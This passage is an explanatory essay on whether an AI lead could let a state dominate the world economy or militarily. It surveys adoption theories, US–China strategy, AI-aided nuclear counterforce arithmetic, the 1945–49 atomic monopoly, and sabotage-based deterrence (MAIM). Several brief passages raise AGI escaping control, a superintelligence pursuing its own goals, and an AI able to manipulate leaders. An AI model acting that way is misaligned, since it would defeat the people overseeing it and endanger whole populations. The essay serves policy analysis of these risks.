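A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects the technology to spread less because, as Bostrom also argues, rivals can't recruit spies in a laboratory staffed by AI. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The point about spies applies to leaks from the laboratory, but less to the robots in Germany, which anyone can buy and take apart.

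The allies might also hesitate, because if countries with 51% of world output could leave the other 49% behind, a majority within the winning bloc could later do the same to its partners. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold a bloc together, and a single country could rely on its own government to prevent a split.

A country that had outgrown the others could still lose its lead once it ran out of technology to discover, because the others could catch up. Davidson suggests that it could avoid this by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy, and would keep it after the others had the same technology. Claiming space resources in this way would preserve an existing advantage, but it would create a new one only if the first country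 to arrive could take more than its share.

Davidson also asks whether a company could achieve economic dominance. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would have most of the world's cognitive labour, but would still need machines and factories. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year in the period just after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. In a later note, Davidson considers dominance more plausible if the company has already gone through an intelligence explosion in software. The government would have strong reasons to step in before then.

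### Inventors and adopters

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, those with uses in many industries, across the whole economy (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). He disagrees with the theory that a country rises by being first in the most important new industries and collecting the profits.

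The Elliott School's page on the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* lists three historical cases. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead over its rivals in the first Industrial Revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery through its economy, which the Netherlands and France did not match. Many accounts instead credit cotton textiles, the fastest-growing industry.

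In the second case, the United States and Germany overtook Britain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Germany led the world in chemicals, but Ding gives more weight to the American use of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many kinds of manufacturing. In the third, Japan challenged the United States but never overtook it. Japanese companies were very successful in consumer electronics and memory chips by the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers. In Ding's account, the countries that adopted new machines best had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to install and adapt them.

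Three cases can't establish a general law, and the countries differed in more than adoption. In 1900, for example, the United States had nearly twice Britain's population. But the cases are evidence against the assumption that whoever invents a technology gains most from it. In an interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding expects a decades-long "diffusion marathon" to decide the AI contest too. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* similarly points out that the two countries with the best models may not benefit most economically, because a country's labour market, finances and social readiness also matter.

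Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, arguing that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, and Karl Benz and Henry Ford from cars, but none of them made his country dominant. Every developed country now has both technologies. Alexander expects the same of AI if it is only as important as electricity, cars or computers. In that case, a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI, much as America's rivals had slightly less stealthy bombers, and could copy what it lacked.

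Alexander thinks the balance of power hardly changed in these cases. Ding's second case suggests it did, since the United States overtook Britain in the age of electricity and mass production. Both can be right that the inventor gained little, but a government that believes Ding still has reason to compete with its rivals.

Alexander makes an exception for an AI that suddenly improves itself beyond anything its rivals have. A six-month lead could then be decisive, but he doubts that anyone could keep control of a system changing so fast. He criticises people who call AI an ordinary technology when others raise safety concerns, then call it a race the country must win. RAND's simulations fit his exception fairly well, since they rarely produced a hundredfold gap without self-improving technology.

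A good reply to both Ding and Alexander is that AI could help with its own adoption. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because few people knew how to use them. Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after engineers had redesigned buildings and production lines around the motors. If an AI could do an engineer's work, a country would no longer have to train a generation of specialists, and the decades that adoption took in Ding's cases might shrink to years.

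That would help followers as well as leaders. A country short of engineers would gain more from such an AI than a country with plenty, provided it could buy or copy one. Ding's theory would then matter less within each country, but the leader could gain an advantage over other countries only by keeping the AI from them, which brings back Davidson's problem with the German factories. AI also can't remove everything that slows adoption. Companies still have to wait for power lines and permits, and workers or voters may resist.

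The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, accepts that AI able to do all human tasks (AGI) would cause "absolutely explosive growth". But the chapter mostly analyses specialised systems, so its estimates can't show how large an advantage the first country with AGI would gain.

### How Washington and Beijing are betting

The American government presents AI as a race. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's promise that America will win it. The paper contrasts the past 25 years, when many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones, with a coming period in which AI transforms the American economy.

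*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or soon will. It argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country that built it would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail.

CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. It could speed up economic growth, give one side more influence over the information people see, and provide new military capabilities. It could also escape control on a large scale, or have political effects at home and abroad. The last two could leave the first builder weaker. If AGI put millions of people out of work, the unrest would begin in the country that deployed it first. CNAS therefore recommends that Washington prepare programmes to cushion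 the social effects, as well as plans to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

The choices also change over time. CNAS describes four periods: both countries are pursuing AGI, one country is close to it, only that country has it, and both have it. The economic argument for racing depends on how long the third period lasts and how much the leader can build during it. CNAS warns that the periods may blur together, because AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. A follower that needed to act early, as in Sytsma's model, might then miss its chance.

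China's leaders seem less convinced that AGI is the right goal. Kyle Chan, a specialist on China, argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. A summary by the Mexican university UDLAP lists these kinds of progress as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. American companies, by contrast, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. Chan (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI. They support the whole chain from chips to applications. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet published in August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by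 2030.

The difference between American and Chinese priorities is real but easy to exaggerate. Chinese companies work on efficiency partly because they can't buy enough advanced chips, and they might spend more on large training runs if they could. CNAS finds a mixture of approaches in China and reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, though it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. The US government also cares about adoption, and its AI Action Plan named slow adoption as the bottleneck.

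If progress remains gradual, China's approach has many advantages. Its companies can copy much of what American laboratories discover, after a delay of some months, and concentrate on using it. Export controls that deny China the best models might not be enough, according to Sytsma's essay, because China could still gain an advantage by deploying AI widely and building infrastructure. An intelligence explosion would favour the American approach, at least while it lasted and China could not copy the results.

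However, China may not be especially good at its chosen strategy. Ding argued in the ChinaTalk interview that the country is better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy. The AI Plus targets are an attempt to change that, and the first is due in 2027.

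## Turning an AI lead into military dominance

A leader that had not yet outgrown its rivals could still use its head start to arm itself. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that whoever leads in superintelligence will have complete military dominance over everyone else, including countries with nuclear weapons.

### A century of weapons research in a decade

Aschenbrenner expects a superintelligence to run as billions of copies, each a better scientist or engineer than any human. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. In the twentieth century, that much progress took armies from horses and trenches to stealth aircraft and intercontinental missiles.

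Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, had had plenty of time to fortify its positions, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, he estimates. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

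By Kokotajlo's arithmetic, a lead of two or three years would then be equivalent to one of 20 to 30 years. For six months to be equivalent to 25 years, research would have to go 50 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough in an intelligence explosion because the first superintelligences might be able to shut down enemy forces by hacking them, before anyone had built a new generation of weapons.

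He also thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage its weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down.

The Gulf War supports the claim that better technology can beat a large army, but it provides little evidence about nuclear deterrents, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Even without facing that threat, the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power. It also fought with weapons that factories had spent years producing and crews had spent years learning to use, and it bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A state that had only just designed its new weapons would have none of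 these advantages.

### What software can do without factories

An AI system could help an army with hacking, intelligence analysis and planning almost as soon as it was ready. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), of RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers on demand. Mitre warned that such a model might enable a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace.

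A sudden wonder weapon of this kind is the first of Mitre's five problems. The others are a broader shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs building weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability during the race. On the balance of power, Mitre cites the history of military innovation to support a view much like Ding's about adoption.

A lead in hacking may also be short, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 followed Anthropic's Mythos by five months. An attacker also can't easily tell whether its malware will work, because testing it on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. The attacker has to practise on a replica, which is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

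Intelligence analysis may be a more dangerous use of AI, because rivals might not notice it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A better model could find missile launchers in that data without any new satellites.

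Most other military advantages require hardware. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. If an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight very well, somebody would still have to build the factories, organise production and train units to use the drones. At each stage, people with conflicting interests would have to agree on thousands of small decisions. AI could speed up much of this, and robots could eventually do the building, but a rival would probably see the factories.

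Armies may also have to reorganise. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) consider how AI affects the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. They advise the American armed forces to use AI to field large numbers of weapons, deceive opponents, make decisions locally and withstand cyberattacks. A country that led in AI but kept a small, centrally directed force might waste much of its advantage.

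Fearon expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in conventional war once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground in view of better sensors. But an army that gets new technology first can still win territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a state whose AI lead gave it much better conventional forces might be able to conquer one that had no nuclear-armed ally.

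### Finding and stopping every weapon

A second-strike capability is a nuclear force that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may outbid the stronger one. North Korea has 7% of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but still can't make it give up what it cares about most.

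To escape this situation, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's weapons, prevent anyone from ordering their use, stop the warheads in flight, or combine the three.

Submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the wakes they leave on the surface. A defender can confuse such a system by jamming its sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. So a country can lose some of its protection for years, though the US never came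 close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In published models of an attack on them, the attacker finds each truck's rough position and bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. Suppose a truck can drive at 60 km/h in any direction and a warhead destroys any truck within 3 km. If the attacker's information is 30 minutes old when the warheads land, the truck could be anywhere within 30 km, and covering that circle takes at least 100 warheads. If AI cuts the delay to six minutes, the theoretical minimum falls to four, but it rises to 16 if the truck then drives twice as fast. Other cheap countermeasures include using decoy trucks, hanging nets over roads and moving under cloud.

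Missiles in fixed silos are easy to locate but can be launched quickly. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which may give the side under attack time to launch its own missiles on warning. Pimpale (2026) suggests in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that an attacker could shorten the warning by firing submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories, which would cover 2,000 km in about 10 minutes.

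An attack on the command system might delay retaliation without preventing it. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell their commanders what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that the defender can repair a hacked network, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired it.

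A missile defence system has less than half an hour to hit warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, possibly among hundreds of decoys. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one proposed American system at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect system would stop only missiles, and a country that feared its rival might build one could put bombs in underwater drones or smuggle them into the rival's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans.

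### A 99% success rate is not enough

Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two survive. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

Missile defence improves these odds. If interceptors stop 90% of the surviving warheads, each of the original 200 has only a 0.1% chance of getting through, and the chance that none does rises to 82%. Even if everything worked as expected, the attacker would still face almost a one-in-five chance of losing a city.

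But warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200. The table assumes the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each separate target.

| Where the 200 warheads are | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Average number left if any survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate places | 2 | 13% | 2.3 |
| 10 submarines with 20 each | 2 | 90% | 21 |
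| 1 submarine with 200 | 2 | 99% | 200 |

Putting the warheads together makes an attacker more likely to destroy them all, but means that many more survive if the attack fails. A defender that wants to be sure of retaliating should therefore spread its weapons out. An attacker has to consider how many warheads would survive a failed attack, as well as the average number that would survive.

One mistake in the attacker's plan can also save many targets at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the defender has decoys the attacker's AI can't recognise. If it does, 100 of its 200 warheads survive; otherwise the strike destroys them all. The attacker can't reduce that 5% risk by firing more missiles at the targets it has identified, because some of those targets would be decoys.

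The attacker also can't easily find out whether the figure is 5% or 50%. It can test a missile or a sensor, but it can't rehearse destroying another country's nuclear forces all at once. Fearon thinks this is an obstacle even for a superintelligence, since it would have no real data for estimating its chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's conclusion that it had located every Chinese weapon enough to launch hundreds of nuclear missiles.

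How much certainty an attacker needs depends partly on politics, and Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about it among nuclear strategists. Many academics think destroying 90% of a large arsenal is of little use, because the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who took that view and believed war was coming anyway might strike with much less than 99.95% confidence.

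An attacker that wanted to dominate the world would also face more than one nuclear power. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A strike that disarmed China but not Russia would not meet this standard.

### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

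Pimpale thinks that nuclear deterrence has lasted mainly because disarming a rival costs too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If each new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, defending becomes cheaper than attacking. The AI leader could then afford constellations of radar satellites to look for submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

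Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, mostly by automating design, testing and paperwork. There is little evidence for such a large saving. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. Eliminating both would make rockets only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, the companies would also have to cut their remaining costs, such as materials and assembly, by about 70–80%. Pimpale argues that components could become much cheaper too. For example, the star trackers that satellites use to navigate can cost over $100,000, though their parts may cost only a few thousand.

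The cost comparison also has to include decoys. An interceptor that costs a tenth as much as a missile may still cost more than a balloon that looks like a warhead. If the follower is only a few months behind in AI, its missiles and decoys will soon become cheaper too.

More accurate weapons might weaken a moral restraint on nuclear attack. Cold War planners expected a strike on Soviet missile silos to kill tens of millions of people through fallout. Pimpale suggests that accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the toll to tens of thousands, which is within the range of death tolls in wars that governments have been willing to start.

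Fearon concludes that neither today's AI nor superintelligence will end mutual vulnerability. A country doesn't need superintelligence to build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide its submarines in a lake. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but thinks the country might then have worse problems than nuclear strategy. Iskander Rehman, in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, similarly expects AI to help countries hide weapons, for example by adding fake launchers to satellite images, as well as find them.

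These replies depend on the defender having enough time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the crucial question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. They expect deterrence to survive gradual progress, but acknowledge that it might not survive an intelligence explosion. Even then, the leading state's army would need time to test new systems and change its plans. That delay is only limited reassurance, because the defender's army would also be slow and might not know that it had to hurry.

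The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Pimpale's attacker needs years to build satellites and interceptors, and rivals could watch it do so. The most worrying case is that better software locates weapons that existing missiles can destroy, so the danger appears before any new hardware does. A country with few warheads and old submarines would be much more vulnerable than Russia.

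Adaptation has its own dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire. A state might also attack its rival's AI projects if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to focus on withstanding the transition, partly by preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race.

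### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that the United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 16 July 1945, when it first tested one, to 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union did. If sole possession of a revolutionary weapon brings control, the United States should have gained control during those four years.

For most of that time, the United States had few atomic weapons and limited means of using them. Declassified figures from the Department of Energy put the stockpile at 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter in a book on how countries without nuclear weapons confront nuclear powers, reports that until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and that they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. It also reports that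 a team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one weapon, and that all the teams together could prepare two a day. At that rate, preparing all 50 weapons in the 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days.

When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit the target. Half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet (about 3 km) away, too far for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima to be effective.

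The Soviet Union also had a strong deterrent without atomic weapons, because its army could have overrun Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could field about ten in Europe in March 1949. American planners thought Soviet troops might conquer the continent in two to six months. They expected to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union for a long time and then fight their way back, because they did not think atomic bombing alone would win the war.

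On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin. The American nuclear monopoly did not deter the blockade, and the United States did not use it to force the roads open. The Western powers supplied the city by air in nearly 280,000 flights, according to Weapons and Warfare, and Moscow lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

The bomb may still have limited what Moscow was willing to do. Soviet leaders made few preparations for a wider war during the blockade and accepted defeat when the airlift succeeded. They had earlier withdrawn their troops from Iran and dropped demands for an occupation zone in Japan and control of the Turkish Straits. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes some of this caution to fear of American bombs, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence of how that fear affected decisions about Berlin. Meanwhile, Moscow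 tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own bomb.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, accept that the nuclear monopoly gave the United States unparalleled influence, but point out that an arms race followed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. They contrast the arms race with Amodei's hope that AI could give democracies an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of American predominance after the Soviet collapse. But that predominance had limits even in 1991, because Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads.

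Military weakness was only part of the reason the United States didn't exploit its monopoly. Some Americans called for a preventive war. President Truman was willing to use the bomb again if war came, but he hoped to avoid it, kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime and for a while supported international control. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that whether an advantage is decisive depends on its owner's values. A government willing to kill millions of people might have seen the monopoly as an opportunity.

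The American nuclear monopoly is an imperfect guide to AI, because AI can speed up AI research, whereas atomic bombs did not help scientists invent better bombs. The American stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, and the monopoly ended just as the stockpile was becoming formidable. A leader in AI that could expand its forces faster might gain a much larger military advantage in four years. But its main rivals already have nuclear weapons, which Stalin lacked during the American monopoly.

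Rehman points out that it was also easier in 1949 to detect that a rival had caught up. American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the Soviet test, though some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. A superintelligence can't be detected this way, so a leader may not know when its monopoly has ended, or whether it ever had one. A superintelligence might also pursue goals of its own, which no one had to worry about with an atomic bomb.

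AI might also give its owner ways to disarm a rival without killing many people. Truman had to choose between bombing cities and leaving the Soviet Union alone. A president who could disable an enemy's missiles by sabotage would have less reason to hold back.

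## Sabotage and preventive attack by rivals

A state that expects its rival's superintelligence to disarm it has a reason to act before the system exists. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, explains in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state starts a preventive war when fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. He uses "preventive attack" more broadly, for anything from cyberattacks and sabotage to missile strikes. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models or the people who build them.

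### When an attack pays

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND use four variables to judge the risk of a preventive attack: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well the available attacks would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*).

A simple inequality captures most of this. Let L be what a state would lose if its rival came to dominate it, and p the chance that this happens if the state waits. Let s be the chance that an attack prevents it, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. A state that waits expects to lose pL. A state that attacks pays C and still expects to lose (1 − s)pL, because the attack may fail. Attacking is better if

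pL > C + (1 − s)pL

which simplifies to p·s·L > C.

Suppose the state is sure that its rival would use a decisive system against it, so that p is simply its belief that the system will be decisive. If L is 100, an attack avoids the following expected losses:

| Chance that the system is decisive | Attack works 20% of the time | Attack works 50% of the time | Attack works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
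| 10% | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 40% | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| 80% | 16 | 40 | 64 |

A covert cyberattack with an expected loss (C) of 3 is worthwhile in every case but one, while a missile strike with an expected loss of 30 is worthwhile in only three. If the state thought there was only a 50% chance that its rival would turn the system against it, all the numbers would halve, and the missile strike would be worthwhile only in the bottom right-hand corner. If a strike were certain to start a war as bad as being dominated, C would be 100 and no strike would be worthwhile.

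Mueller similarly argues that rivals may be tempted to launch attacks that take few resources, even when the attacks will probably fail. But attacks small enough to hide also tend to do less damage.

The inequality depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a rapid, lasting shift in power. The same beliefs can therefore lead one government to race and another to attack. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he recognises that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it, since big promises attract investment.

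### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this danger, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this should deter states from trying.

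States can escalate against a rival's AI project in steps, each of which gives the rival a chance to back down. They start by spying on one another's projects. If they see a threat, they can move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, they predict only that it "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. The prediction is easier to defend, because Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing thinks this way yet.

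MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival can finish the system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

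According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. States also need a shared idea of what would provoke an attack, and enough time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to discuss red lines, allow inspections and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

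### Seeing a rival's project

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a new algorithm that needs few extra chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

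Kaplan reported modest training runs for most of the 2026 Claude models, which supports Arnold's worry about algorithms. An intelligence explosion would also need compute for experiments and for running many AI researchers, and that compute is harder to hide. But a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one serving customers. To tell them apart, a rival would probably need a spy in the company or access to its network, and could then steal the company's methods too.

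Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. David Abecassis argues that this is circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development. A state can't credibly threaten to punish work it can't see, but it needs that threat to get the inspections that would reveal the work. It could threaten something more visible instead, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist this as blackmail.

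### Data centres and algorithms

The most advanced AI projects depend on facilities that are hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the hardware costs billions of dollars, that the data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be built underground easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of its conflict with the United States, not to stop an AI project.

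If an attacker destroys a data centre, the researchers still know the algorithms and may have copies of the models elsewhere. If someone tampers with a training run, Abecassis notes, the developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both countries but stops neither, though he admits that the sample of games is small.

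A delay may be enough for the attacker, though. Given the gaps measured in late 2026, an attack that set the leading American developers back six months would remove most or all of their lead over China, provided China escaped retaliation. Russia is much further behind and would gain little from a single delay. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest it might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

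A leader can protect itself by spreading its compute across many sites, strengthening their defences and keeping spare capacity. Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such protection takes a lot of time and effort away from research. They also think that a state which protects its project this way while refusing to negotiate would confirm its rivals' fears.

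The disagreement leads to opposite advice. Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so that everyone knows no bid for dominance can succeed. Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, wants the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that attacking it looks pointless. In the inequality, resilience lowers s but may also raise p, because a rival that sees the leader burying its data centres will question its reasons for doing so.

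Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that covert sabotage could become impossible, for instance because AI has made networks much more secure. States could then deter one another only by threatening missile attacks, and a crisis would begin at a high level of escalation.

### Red lines and time to react

Hendrycks and Khoja's main proposed red line is fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. Laboratories are approaching this line gradually. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude did none of the measured research fully autonomously, while Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting. A Chinese official who read both statements could conclude either that American companies were well short of the line or that they were already crossing it.

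A leader can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) contrasts such steps with a nuclear missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Small acts of sabotage could also show a leader what its rival won't tolerate. These are good answers, but AI developers often can't predict what their next model will be capable of, whereas an attacker usually has some idea of how much damage it is about to do.

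MAIM fits best when AI progress is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to act. Abecassis warns that an intelligence explosion could be too quick for rivals to notice and respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one side dominate or give the other a clear reason to attack.

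Sarah Kreps, whose chapter appears in the same volume as Mueller's, thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long, uncertain approach to AGI. She suggests a faster race could be safer if it were more transparent. Such a race would shorten the period of confusion but also give rivals less time to check what they had seen.

### Whether a rival would risk war

The leader can try to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. These past preventive attacks are a poor guide here because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

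China may also have less reason to attack than MAIM assumes. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, wrecking American laboratories would cut off the research China hoped to copy.

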